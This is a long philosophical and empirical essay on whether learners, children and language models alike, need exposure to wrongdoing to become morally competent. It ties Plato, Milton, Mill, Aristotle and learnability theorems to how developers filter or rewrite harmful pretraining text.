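# Does Moral Competence Require Exposure to Wrongdoing? Evidence from Children and Its Meaning for Curated AI Training

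## What moral competence and exposure to wrongdoing mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text describes wrongdoing or is itself wrongdoing, such as a threat or a fraudulent offer. Developers who want a well-behaved model have to decide whether to keep such text in the training data. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) traces a much older question, how people acquire moral norms, back to antiquity. People learn right from wrong in a world where wrongs happen, and it is not obvious whether they learn because of those wrongs or despite them.

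Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, describe what they did with a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, a third is on the ground, and postcards of this kind were popular souvenirs. A copyright line and an invitation to post a comment follow the caption, and nothing on the page condemns the lynching.

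The researchers chose to rewrite it rather than delete it. They had a small language model turn it into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that people did very hurtful things to others, often out of racism. In their instructions for this format, they asked for troubling ideas to be "understood rather than copied", and in a related set they warned that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing". An earlier, plainer instruction had produced text so sanitised that it lost critical details. The final method also loses some. The excerpt printed in the paper leaves out Duluth, 1920 and the souvenir trade, and it puts the bodies in trees, which the original caption does not mention.

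Maini and colleagues took inspiration from how children learn, and they found that models whose training included such rewritten text carried out fewer harmful requests than models trained on only the cleanest pages. Regardless of that result, the choice between deleting and rewriting depends on whether a learner needs contact with wrongdoing to become morally competent, or whether contact merely helps or even does damage. Both "morally competent" and "contact" have several meanings, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them.

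### The parts of moral competence

Moral competence is the ability to recognise what is morally at stake in a situation, judge it correctly, give reasons for the judgement and act accordingly. Suppose four-year-old Leo sees Ana pull a toy truck out of Ben's hands. Leo recognises what is at stake if he notices that the truck was Ben's and that Ben is upset. He judges the situation correctly if he concludes that Ana should not have taken the truck, and he gives reasons if he can say why. He acts accordingly if he does not take the truck from Ben the next day, even though he badly wants it.

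These abilities do not always occur together. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, separates the capacity to understand moral reasons from the capacity to shape one's behaviour by them. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar division and adds that a person may know the right action and be disinclined to take it, or may be terrible at understanding reasons and still tend to do the right thing.

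The understanding half also involves several skills, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at another. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave six language models and a group of ordinary people the same short stories and had other people compare the answers in pairs. On 12 stories from published collections, the models did as well as the humans or better on every measure. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories without morally loaded language and mixed the relevant details with irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at picking out the morally relevant features, but none did significantly worse at drawing a clear conclusion.

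The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best human answer to each story. Its results for models are also out of date. Lazar describes a later test with 1,000 cases, in which distracting material hardly changed the features that newer models picked out. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly. The earlier experiment still shows that a test can't measure whether a learner recognises the relevant features of a case if it supplies them in a tidy summary.

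Most research on models measures moral judgment, usually by how well it agrees with people's. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that all but one asked models for verdicts, and that 52 scored those verdicts against a reference answer, such as the opinions of crowd-workers. Only 23 examined whether models could weigh the morally relevant features of a case, and only 27 examined the quality of their reasons. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

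Kilov and colleagues use an analogy from arithmetic to argue that agreement with people's moral judgments does not establish moral competence. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would know a lot about people but might know no mathematics. They also point to earlier work in which researchers flipped models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important. The philosopher Joshua May, in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), distinguishes morally appropriate outputs from appropriate outputs that rest on morally relevant considerations. In judging a lie to one's spouse, a competent judge would consider whether it protects a surprise party, but not whether it was told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

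Agreement with people's moral judgments is still some evidence of moral competence. A system could hardly match human verdicts on thousands of unfamiliar cases without having learned some of what people respond to. But this evidence is weakest in unusual cases and in cases where the majority is wrong, which is where it would be most useful.

Snoswell and colleagues raise a deeper problem with the word "correctly" in the definition, which is that reasonable people disagree on many complex moral questions, and there may be no single right answer. They propose checking whether verdicts fall within an acceptable range, are backed by adequate reasons, are consistent across similar cases, and are mistaken only in understandable ways. This problem hardly matters for Ben's truck but matters a great deal for questions like euthanasia, so a study that scores answers to such questions as right or wrong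 needs more caution than one about snatching.

Researchers also define moral competence in different ways. *Discerning What Matters* defines it as the ability to act on moral principles and measures five things, all from written answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses a narrower definition from psychology, the ability to deliberate consistently about ethical problems, and measures it with a questionnaire about two dilemmas, which doesn't test conduct. A finding that something "improves moral competence" therefore means little unless readers know which part of it the researchers measured.

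### Kinds of exposure

A learner can hear or read about a wrong, witness it, suffer it or commit it. The first two are contact with *depicted wrongdoing*, which someone else commits. Committing a wrong is *enacted wrongdoing*. Suffering a wrong fits neither term, because the learner is the victim of a wrong that someone else commits.

Exposure also varies in whether anyone marks the act as wrong. A marked act is a *negative example*, an instance the learner can place on the wrong side of a rule. Without the mark, the learner knows only that the act happened. Leo's case shows how much the mark changes the information the learner gets.

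| Leo's part in the theft | Nobody marks it as wrong | Someone marks it as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He hears of it | Ana boasts about her new truck. Leo learns that taking is possible and that it pays. | His mother tells him what Ana did and that the truck was Ben's. Leo has a rule on her word, without having seen anyone hurt. |
| He witnesses it | Ben cries, Ana plays, the teacher looks away. Leo sees the harm and the gain together, and perhaps a hint that teachers allow it. | The teacher hands the truck back and explains. Leo can connect the rule with the tears he saw. |
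| He suffers it | Leo loses his own truck. He knows how that feels, and may conclude that taking is bad or that he should grab first. | The teacher holds Ana responsible. Leo can tell a wrong from bad luck, such as a truck that rolls under a sofa. |
| He commits it | Leo has the truck. The reward encourages him to take again, unless the owner's crying bothers him. | Leo has to give the truck back and hears why. He learns that the rule binds him too. |

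The two columns partly overlap, because a mark need not come from an adult. Ben's crying may help mark the theft as wrong. Nichols describes a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's crying than at a synthetic cry or white noise of the same loudness. In a later study, six-month-olds often leaned towards a distressed baby or touched it. So a child's own response to distress can make a theft look bad before anyone comments on it. How much this response contributes is a central question. Distress cannot be the whole mark, since children also cry when a doctor vaccinates them, and the doctor has done nothing wrong.

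Leo's teacher has told him that Ana was wrong to take Ben's truck, but one case does not show how widely the rule applies. Nichols gives the example of the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. A Mbuti child and an English child could watch the same theft, hear the same rebuke and begin to learn different rules. Nichols also distinguishes thinking that people should not do something from thinking that one is required to stop them. Leo might learn that people should not steal without learning that he should stop them, and so do nothing during the next theft.

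In this scheme, the Duluth page depicts wrongdoing without marking it, while the rewritten conversation marks the wrongdoing it depicts and gives a reason. Maini and colleagues also tried marking text without giving a reason. They inserted a warning label at random points in unsafe passages and never in safe ones, so that a model could learn which text was suspect.

### How developers train a language model

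A language model learns its behaviour from examples, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, rather than from a written list of rules. It is a network of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths so that it does a little better.

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in passages from a very large body of writing. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, facts, and the ways people talk about right and wrong, including what a swindler would say as well as what a judge would say. The product of this stage, a *base model*, continues text and has no settled character.

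*Midtraining* is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining, in which developers use more carefully selected text. *Post-training* then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular character. In their experiments, Maini and colleagues post-trained the model on a large set of sample conversations, to teach it to follow instructions, and on examples of how to handle harmful requests.

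Nearly all the wrongdoing in pretraining text is depicted wrongdoing, because the words belong to someone other than the model, such as a swindler. Enacted wrongdoing enters training when developers train a model to produce wrongful output in its own role, such as bad advice given as the assistant.

Developers have three main ways to change how much wrongdoing a model reads about, and in what form. *Filtering* removes documents or passages because of their content. Maini and colleagues used classifiers, programs that sort text, to score each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Such programs can misjudge harmless text. One model they tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, on grounds of self-harm and radiation, and another flagged a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". Their scale also counts depictions of violence as unsafe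 even when the writer condemns the violence. A strict filter of this kind would remove both marked and unmarked wrongdoing, so it could discard a sober history of lynching along with a souvenir postcard of one.

*Recontextualisation* rewrites harmful text so that it keeps the facts and explains what is wrong. Maini and colleagues used it for documents with scores from 1 to 3. The corpus may contain about as much wrongdoing as before, but more of it is identified as wrong. *Upsampling* leaves the existing text alone and adds more text of a chosen kind, such as stories in which a character behaves well. This changes the proportions, but a model can still read all the harmful text it would have read before. Developers can combine all three methods. For documents with scores of 4 and 5, Maini and colleagues wrote dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then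 turned them into short educational articles.

### Necessary, helpful or harmful

People who argue about exposure to wrongdoing often defend different claims. Some claim that exposure is necessary, so that no learner becomes morally competent without it. Others make the weaker claim that exposure helps, meaning that a learner with more of it, or more of a particular kind, becomes more competent than a similar learner with less. Still others claim that exposure does harm by making the learner less competent.

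If moral competence requires exposure to wrongdoing, then no learner can become competent without it. A single competent learner who had never encountered wrongdoing in any form would refute this claim. Experiments in which children did better after hearing stories about thieves would not establish it, because the children who didn't hear the stories might have become just as competent in another way, perhaps by practising sharing or hearing which toys belong to whom.

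Whether exposure helps depends partly on the amount. Even if a child needs to see some theft to understand it, the fiftieth stolen toy may teach nothing. And even if a lot of exposure does harm, a child may still need a little. A child whose toys are taken every day may learn mainly to grab, but might have learned nothing about theft in a nursery where no toy was ever taken.

The same exposure can also improve one part of moral competence and harm another. A detailed account of how shoplifters work could make a teenager quicker to recognise shoplifting and more likely to try it. Researchers would correctly report a benefit if they measured only recognition and harm if they measured only conduct. The kind of exposure matters too, since proof that committing theft makes a child worse would be little evidence about the effects of reading about theft.

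Lazar observes that language models learn good moral reasoning by predicting text from the internet, which is full of bad moral reasoning, and asks why. The bad reasoning may have done no harm, it may have provided a contrast that the good reasoning needed, or it may have done damage that post-training repaired. All three explanations are consistent with today's models reasoning well. To distinguish them, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models with and without the bad material and compare them at each stage of training.

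That comparison is more feasible with models than with children. Nobody has raised a child who never saw, heard of, suffered or committed a wrong. A model trained only on documents with a score of 0 comes closer to that condition, though documents the classifier mistakenly scored 0 may still expose it to wrongdoing.

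## Philosophical arguments about knowing wrong and being good

Philosophers argued about whether young people should be exposed to wrongdoing long before anyone tested the question experimentally. They disagree less than their reputations suggest. Plato is usually cited in favor of shielding the young, but he wanted judges to understand injustice thoroughly. John Milton, the usual source for the case for exposure, made an exception for children.

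### Plato on stories and judges

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and his companions design an imaginary city, including the schooling of its guardians, the class that will defend and govern it. Schooling starts with stories, and Socrates wants to throw out most of the ones that Greek mothers and nurses told. He singles out Hesiod's tale of the god Cronos, who takes revenge on his father Uranus and then suffers at the hands of his own son.

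1. A young mind is soft and takes whatever impression someone stamps on it.
2. The young cannot tell an allegory from a plain report.
3. Opinions that enter the mind at that age tend to be "indelible and unalterable".
4. So the first stories children hear should teach virtue, and the city should reject stories that teach the opposite.

Socrates would keep the tale of Cronos from the young even if it were true. He fears that a son who hears it will think he is only copying the greatest of the gods if he savagely punishes his own father. His concern is with wrongdoing that a god's example seems to justify, which is narrower than a fear of villains in general. He lets poets tell stories of wrongdoers who suffer for what they did, provided they explain that the wicked were wretched because they needed punishment and that the punishment did them good.

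The second and third premises are factual claims about children, and Plato offers little evidence for either. If early opinions really are indelible, as the third premise says, a child with a good start could safely hear about Cronos at fifteen, so the argument supports delay rather than lifelong protection. The third premise also raises a problem for Socrates' own proposal that elders should try to persuade children that no citizen has ever quarrelled with another. Children will find out that this is false, probably soon, and will then have some reason to doubt whatever else the elders taught them.

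Socrates also forbids the future guardians to act the parts of cowards or foul-mouthed drunks, because imitation that continues from youth becomes habit. But in the same passage he insists that they must know about bad men and women.

Socrates' companion Glaucon suggests that the best judges, like the best doctors, will be those who have dealt with all sorts of people. Plato has Socrates reply that the two cases differ. A doctor treats bodies with the mind, so having been ill does not impair the doctor's work and teaches something useful. But a judge governs souls with a soul, and a soul that is or has been evil cannot treat anything well. A good judge must therefore be old, a "late learner" of injustice who has studied it over many years as "an alien thing in alien souls" and never found it in their own.

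Socrates admits that this upbringing leaves good people easily deceived when young, because they have in themselves no pattern of how bad people feel and think. In the truck example, a well-raised child might behave perfectly and still fail to notice that Ana is lying about whose truck it is. Plato accepts this weakness for some decades in exchange for a sound character, and expects study to repair it. He still holds that a judge must learn about injustice, but later in life and by studying it in other people, which requires that other people have done wrong.

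The weak point in Plato's argument is his claim that a good person can learn to understand badness, while a bad one can never understand virtue. His experienced rogue is sharp among other rogues but stupid among decent people, whom he distrusts for no reason. Such people are familiar, but if long study can give a good person an understanding of badness, it is unclear why it could not give a reformed thief an understanding of virtue. Plato needs past wrongdoing to damage a person's judgment permanently, and he asserts this without arguing for it. In a note, his translator Paul Shorey also raises a doubt about how the good person learns, quoting the novelist George Eliot's view that the higher nature learns to understand the lower only through "a good deal of hard experience".

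### Milton on untested virtue

In his 1644 pamphlet *Areopagitica*, Milton urged the English Parliament to drop its order requiring a licenser to approve books before printers could publish them. His case for reading bad books along with good ones can be set out in five steps.

1. In this world good and evil grow up together and look so alike that people know good by knowing evil.
2. A virtuous person sees what vice has to offer, tells it apart from the good, and chooses the good anyway.
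3. Nobody can do this without knowing evil.
4. Reading is the safest way to get to know it.
5. So adults should be free to read books of every kind.

The second step makes claims about strength and merit as well as knowledge. Milton admires the person who can look at vice's attractions "and yet abstain, and yet distinguish, and yet prefer that which is truly better". Such a person needs knowledge to distinguish and strength to abstain. Milton's scorn for "a fugitive and cloistered virtue, unexercised and unbreathed" is mostly about strength, and he compares such virtue to a runner who slinks out of the race. On merit, he holds that forced obedience earns no praise. He writes that God put a tempting object in front of Adam and left him free, and that "herein consisted his merit".

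Merit is how much credit a person deserves, and it is not part of moral competence. Suppose Leo has no interest in trucks. He earns no special credit for leaving Ben's truck alone, but the truck is at least as safe with him as with a boy who is tempted by it and manages to resist.

The claim that facing temptation builds moral strength is relevant to moral competence because it is a prediction about conduct, but it is a guess. A man who has given up drinking might become better at staying sober by walking past a bar every evening, or he might do better if he avoided it. The comparison with athletic training makes the first outcome sound natural but gives no reason to expect it.

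Even if trial strengthens people, it requires temptation, and people can be tempted when no one has done wrong. Milton's own Adam shows this, since the forbidden fruit tempted him before any human had sinned. Similarly, a truck that Ben has left on a shelf can tempt Leo in a nursery where no child has ever stolen. So the arguments from merit and strength support letting people face temptation, which is different from showing them wrongdoing.

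Milton's claim about knowledge is narrower than his admirers often suppose. He calls knowing good by evil the "doom" that Adam fell into, and he begins his conclusion with "As therefore the state of man now is". He is describing people who already live among deceptive mixtures of good and evil, and for them his point is strong. Someone looking for an honest merchant in a market full of swindlers needs to know how swindlers talk. But it doesn't follow that people in a better world couldn't have known good without knowing evil.

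Milton also grants that "children and childish men" lack the skill to make good use of dangerous books, and that others may urge them to stay away, but he denies that licensing could force them to. His reply to Plato is likewise mainly practical. A censor of poetry would also have to censor songs, dances, balconies and company, because people learn bad manners in "a thousand other ways". This is a good argument against partial shielding, but it is hard to reconcile with any claim that people need bad books, since those other ways would also supply the knowledge of evil.

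Milton praises the poet Edmund Spenser for sending the knight Guyon through the cave of Mammon, the god of riches, with a "palmer", a pilgrim who acts as his guide, so that Guyon might see and know and yet abstain. Milton misremembered the poem, in which Guyon enters the cave without the palmer. What a young person learns from meeting vice may depend heavily on whether a guide is present, but Milton treats both cases as trial.

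### Mill on meeting error

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a related argument about opinions. If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, they still lose the "clearer perception and livelier impression of truth, produced by its collision with error". The argument rests on the premises that people who have never heard an objection cannot answer it, and that an unchallenged belief becomes a formula people repeat without feeling its meaning or acting on it.

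Applied to morals, Mill's argument is mainly about the ability to give reasons, and to a lesser degree about the link between judgment and conduct. A student who has never read what slavery's defenders wrote can still know that slavery was wrong. But the student may be unable to explain what was wrong with the claim that slaves were better off than free labourers, and may fail to recognise a similar excuse when an employer offers it today.

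Mill's argument is narrower than it first appears. He is writing about false opinions, not acts such as Ana's snatching. He also exempts subjects such as geometry, where there is nothing to say for the wrong side, and there is little to say for snatching toys. Earlier in the book he limits his principle of liberty to people with mature faculties, so, like Milton, he is not giving advice about young children.

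Mill also gives a reason to doubt that real opponents are necessary. Where an important truth has no opponents, he wants people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could devise. He thinks it is better to hear a view from someone who believes it, but if an invented opponent can provide much of the same benefit, a learner can gain from confronting error without anyone actually being in the wrong.

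### Aristotle on practice

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that virtue comes from doing rather than from knowing about its opposite. People have eyesight before they use it, but they acquire the virtues by exercising them, as they become builders by building. He holds that virtues are settled dispositions and that "dispositions arise out of similar activities", so people become just by acting justly and intemperate by acting intemperately. This is why he says that the habits people form from youth make "all the difference".

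Aristotle holds that a child can act justly without yet being just, because a beginner can do the right thing by luck or at someone else's prompting. A just person knows what the act is, chooses it for its own sake and does so from a firm character. *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* (Burnyeat, 1980) explains how practice might make a beginner just. Burnyeat writes that I may hear and believe that an action is noble, but I have not really learned it until I have come to love such actions and enjoy doing them. Leo can spend months believing his teacher that sharing is good before he discovers, by sharing, that he likes it. He would not have discovered this by watching Ana steal.

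On this account, a child's own wrongdoing seems only harmful, since every theft is practice in stealing. But an apprentice builder who lays a crooked wall, notices and pulls it down could be said to have practised either laying crooked walls or getting walls straight. Aristotle's principle does not settle which of these is the "similar activity". If the correction counts as part of the activity, then a theft followed by giving the truck back might be practice in justice.

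Aristotle expects people to make errors as they grow up. He says later in the work that shame suits the young because they live by their feelings and so make many mistakes, and shame holds them back. He also advises adults to find out which faults they tend towards and pull hard the other way, like someone straightening a bent stick. Yet he thinks people can recognize these tendencies from what gives them pleasure, without first acting on them. Correction makes use of errors in his account, but his argument doesn't require learners to commit any.

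Burnyeat's account of practice explains well how a child comes to care about acting rightly, but less well how the child learns to spot a cheat. Leo can like sharing and still not know whether he may take back a toy he lent, or whether a trade that left Ben in tears was fair. To judge such cases, he needs to know where the rule stops applying. Whether good examples alone could teach him that is partly a formal question about learning from one-sided examples.

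### Whether good needs a contrast

A more abstract argument would make contact with wrong necessary for everyone, whatever their age or circumstances.

1. People notice a quality only if they have met something that lacks it.
2. Someone who had met only good conduct would have met nothing that lacks goodness.
3. So that person would not know what good conduct is.

Philosophers have often discussed a related argument, that God had to permit evil because good cannot exist without it. J. L. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that this fails to reconcile an all-powerful, wholly good God with the existence of evil. If everything were red, nobody would notice redness or have a word for it, but everything would still be red. God could likewise have made everything good, though people would not have noticed. Mackie added that even if good did require an opposite, a minute amount of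 evil would be enough, just as a speck of another colour would be enough to contrast with red.

Mackie's point that everything could be red without anyone noticing helps against the theologian, but not against someone who thinks children need contrast to learn, since moral competence includes recognising what is at stake. His point that a minute dose of evil would provide enough contrast matters more for learning. It means that the contrast argument, even if sound, justifies very little wrongdoing and could not be used to defend a violent childhood.

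How much exposure to wrongdoing a learner needs depends on what the learner has to do. Seeing one blue speck is enough to learn that not everything is red, but not to learn to tell crimson from scarlet. Milton worried about evils that closely resemble goods, and telling those apart is more like the second task. One example of theft might teach Leo what stealing is but leave him unable to recognize a clever swindle.

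The second premise also leaves out other possible sources of contrast. Morally neutral acts, such as tying a shoelace or lining up by height, are already examples of something that lacks moral goodness. Harms that nobody inflicted, such as a fall in the playground, provide a contrast with being well. A child could also imagine an act that nobody has performed. The contrast argument needs to rule out all of these, and its premises alone do not.

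Mackie made a related point about character. As the philosophy blogger exapologist (2008) summarises it in *Notes on Mackie's "Evil and Omnipotence"*, pain and disease may well be necessary for sympathy, patience and courage, but wickedness is not. This weakens the idea that virtue needs a wicked adversary, because a child can learn patience from a week ill in bed and sympathy from a friend's broken arm. The point does not extend to forgiveness or standing up to a bully, which make sense only where someone has done wrong, or seems to have.

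### What a wrongdoer knows

All these arguments would allow a learner to keep some distance from wrongdoing. Herbert Morris's essay *Lost Innocence* (1976) bears on a kind of knowledge that this distance might make impossible. In the biblical story, Adam and Eve already knew that eating the fruit was forbidden, because God had told them. Yet their eyes opened only after they ate it, and they were ashamed, so they must have learned something other than the rule.

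One candidate is what guilt feels like, and another is self-knowledge. Goldberg, in a dissertation on moral innocence, connects its loss with understanding that one can oneself be an agent of evil. Leo may have seen several children snatch toys and thought of snatching as something other children do. When Ben cries because of him, he learns that he can do wrong too, which he had not learned from watching the others. The difference resembles the one Burnyeat draws between believing that an act is noble and having taken it to heart.

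This is a problem for Plato's judge, who knows injustice only from seeing it in other people. Such a judge might be too confident that he would never be unjust, and people who think they are incapable of a wrong have little reason to guard against it. Plato could answer that first-hand knowledge of injustice is not worth the harm, because a soul that learned injustice by practising it can no longer be trusted to judge.

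People can gain at least some of this knowledge without deliberately doing wrong. Someone who badly wanted to steal but stopped has learned much the same thing about themselves as a thief has. Someone who hurts a friend with a careless remark can learn what guilt is like. A murderer may know something about murder that nobody else does, but other people recognise murder as wrong, explain why and refrain from it without that knowledge. To show that wrongdoing is necessary for moral competence, a philosopher would have to name a part of competence that depends on what only the wrongdoer knows. Self-distrust is the most promising candidate, but resisting temptation seems able to teach that too.

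### What argument can settle without evidence

Plato and Milton both think that a good judge of conduct must know about wrong, and argument alone can establish this, since nobody can judge that an act was theft without some idea of taking what belongs to another. But a person can know what would count as theft without having encountered one. A teacher can tell a class on the first morning not to take other people's things, before anyone has done so. A child in that class could, without contradiction, grow up able to recognise theft, condemn it for good reasons and refrain from it without ever learning of an actual theft, so moral competence does not logically require contact with wrongdoing.

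Exposure to wrongdoing could still be necessary for human beings, in the way that sleep is. Four-year-olds may understand the teacher's words at once, or only after one of them loses a truck. Defining virtue carefully cannot settle which is true, or whether early impressions last for life, whether temptation strengthens people or wears them down, or whether someone who has done wrong judges worse ever after. Plato and Milton each based an argument on an answer to one of these questions.

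## Whether a rule can be learned from permitted acts alone

Learning theorists first studied learning from correct examples alone in the case of grammar. A child learning English hears mostly correct sentences, and adults seldom list incorrect ones, yet the child learns that "Kicked Mary the boy" isn't English. A rule of conduct divides acts into permitted and forbidden ones, much as a grammar divides strings of words into correct and incorrect ones, so a child who saw only permitted acts would be in the same position as one who heard only correct sentences.

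### A guess that nothing corrects

A learner who sees only permitted acts can discover that his guess about a rule is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. Suppose Leo joins a nursery where children borrow toys from a shared shelf, and everyone follows the rules without mentioning them. He wonders whether a child may keep a toy for at most ten minutes or for as long as she likes. If he wrongly guesses that there is a ten-minute limit, he will find out when a child eventually keeps a puzzle for half an hour. If he wrongly guesses that there is no limit, every loan he sees will fit his guess.

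With two candidates, Leo should assume the ten-minute limit until he sees a longer loan. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) give an equivalent example with strings of letters in *Language Generation in the Limit*. If the list of candidates is finite, a learner can always reach the right answer eventually, but no fixed number of examples guarantees it, because the deciding example may come later.

An infinite list can defeat this remedy. Let the candidates be a limit of one minute, two minutes, three minutes and so on without end, plus "no limit". In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can master a list with this structure from permitted examples alone. Johnson, in *Gold’s Theorem and cognitive science*, sets out the proof in a simple form, which works like this in the nursery:

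1. Show Leo one-minute loans until he settles on a one-minute limit. Then add two-minute loans until he settles on two minutes, and carry on upwards.
2. If at some stage he won't settle on the current limit, keep showing him loans up to that limit forever. He is then in a nursery whose rule he never learns.
3. If he always settles and then moves up, he changes his mind forever. The loans eventually cover every length, so the true rule is "no limit", and he never settles on it.

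A smarter child would do no better, because the proof covers every possible method of guessing a rule from examples, including methods with unlimited memory or a strong preference for simple rules.

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which learning from permitted examples succeeds. Every candidate rule must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of examples it permits such that no narrower candidate permits them all. A single twenty-minute loan is a tell-tale for the twenty-minute limit. "No limit" has none, because any finite set of loans has a longest one, and a limit of that length would permit them all. If Leo could rule out "no limit", he could succeed by always guessing that the limit was the length of the longest loan he had seen.

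Negative examples also solve the problem. If the teacher says that twenty-one minutes is too long, Leo can rule out "no limit" and every limit above twenty minutes. Gold showed that learners can learn far larger collections of languages when they get both positive and negative examples, labelled as such. But the teacher can label twenty-one minutes as too long before any child has kept a toy that long. So even where Gold's theorem applies, it supports a need for labels but doesn't settle whether anyone has to do wrong.

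Johnson doubts that we can learn much about real children from the theorem. Gold's learner may take any finite amount of time, whereas children learn their language within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. Gold's learner must also succeed on every possible sequence of examples, including misleading ones, but nobody chooses the loans Leo sees in order to mislead him. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, a limit that doesn't affect everyday sums. This seems right, and it means that Gold's theorem doesn't show that children need negative examples. The two-candidate problem is more ordinary and harder to dismiss, because Leo can correct an over-generous guess only if he learns something from what he doesn't see.

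### Producing permitted acts and detecting forbidden ones

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task so that the learner only has to produce new sentences in the true language, rather than name the language. They proved that a learner can eventually do this from correct examples alone for any collection of candidate languages that can be numbered first, second, third and so on, provided each language contains infinitely many sentences.

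The nursery example shows why this task is easier. Once Leo has seen a twelve-minute loan, he can safely keep a toy for five minutes or eleven without knowing the limit, because every limit he still considers possible allows it. In harder cases, the surviving candidates, meaning the languages that fit the examples so far, may have no new sentence in common. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method then goes down the numbered list and picks out each surviving candidate that lies inside all the surviving ones before it. These form a nested chain. The true language eventually joins the chain and stays there, so any sentence a learner takes from a late enough link also belongs to the true language, even though the learner never knows which link that language is.

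However, the learner may use an ever narrower part of the language. A child who learned this way might follow every rule without discovering most of what the rules allow.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether a detector that receives true statements one at a time can determine whether a language model ever produces a false one. They proved that this is possible exactly when Gold's original task is possible. If a detector can identify the set of truths, it can check the model's outputs against that set. Conversely, they use a detector to identify the set of truths by treating each candidate set as if it were the model under test. The examples eliminate candidates that leave out a truth, the detector eliminates those that include a falsehood, and the first remaining candidate is the right one.

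If experts also label false statements as false, the detector only needs to check whether the model produces any of them. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable collection.

Their own illustration overstates their impossibility result. They take as candidates the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, and state that no detector exists for this collection. But the smallest number in each set is a tell-tale, so a learner could guess the multiples of the smallest number it had seen. The toy loans are a better example of a collection for which no detector exists.

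Behaving well may be like producing correct sentences, and judging wrongs like detecting errors. If so, a learner raised only on good examples might behave well but still be poor at recognising wrongdoing, the weakness Plato accepted in well-raised young people. Researchers have looked for a similar weakness in language models by training them with and without toxic text.

The theorems can't establish this about people, though. Producing *any* new permitted act is much easier than behaving well. If Ben falls off the climbing frame, Leo should help him, and doing something else harmless, such as tying his shoelace, isn't enough. Leo can also learn the reason for a rule. If he knows that the time limit exists so that everyone gets a turn, he can work out that keeping a toy all morning is unfair without seeing any permitted or forbidden examples. In formal terms, knowing the reason leaves him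 fewer candidate rules to consider.

Karbasi and colleagues also assume that every statement is clearly true or false and that every label is correct. They argue that if detection is impossible under these conditions, it will be harder in practice. That is fair, but their positive result depends on the same assumptions, so it may not hold in practice. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong. Both questions matter for children, who get a limited number of labels from adults who sometimes rebuke the wrong child.

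### Learning how far a prohibition extends

Shaun Nichols's encyclopedia entry *Moral Learning* considers the opposite case, in which the learner sees violations, marked as violations, and has to work out how far the rule extends. For example, if a teacher tells Leo off for taking toys, the learner has to work out whether the rule forbids only taking them or also letting other children take them.

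In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that people can answer such questions with the *size principle*, which also helps to explain how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside another, the smaller one is more probable, other things being equal. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) explains this with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

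The calculation for a moral rule is the same. Suppose the narrow rule covers 4 types of act, all of them ways of taking a toy from someone. The wide rule covers those 4 plus 8 ways of letting someone else take it, for a total of 12. Leo hears three rebukes, all for taking. If each rebuke is equally likely to concern any type of act that the rule covers, the probability of the three rebukes is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)³, or 1 in 1,728, under the wide one. The rebukes are therefore 3³, or 27, times as probable under the narrow rule. If Leo had initially thought the wide rule nine times as likely as the narrow one, he should now think the narrow rule three times as likely as the wide one.

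This depends on how the rebukes come about. A teacher can easily see a child snatch a truck but may not notice another child standing by. If she would have rebuked only the snatchers under either rule, Leo can learn nothing about bystanders from the three rebukes.

People do seem to learn in roughly this way. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who learned a rule from examples of people causing a bad outcome applied it to others who caused one, but not to people who failed to prevent one. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether a group's size affects how widely people apply a rule. They showed 480 adults an island, usually with two groups of inhabitants, and marked four members of one group as breaking a rule by wearing, say, a ribbon. Adults confined the rule to that group in 54% of interpretable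 trials when it made up 20% of the island, and in 43% when it made up 80%. Seven- and eight-year-olds showed a similar pattern, with 33% and 18%. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both cases.

The size principle can't be the whole explanation. With a 20% group, four violations favour the narrow rule by 5⁴ = 625 to 1, yet adults extended the rule to the other group 28% of the time, and children 52%. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out favouring rules that apply to everyone. Learners need some bias of this kind, because the smallest hypothesis is that the rule forbids only the acts they have already seen punished. The experiments with artificial syllable patterns in *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* also count against the principle itself, because a rule's specificity did not seem to affect how easily people learned it.

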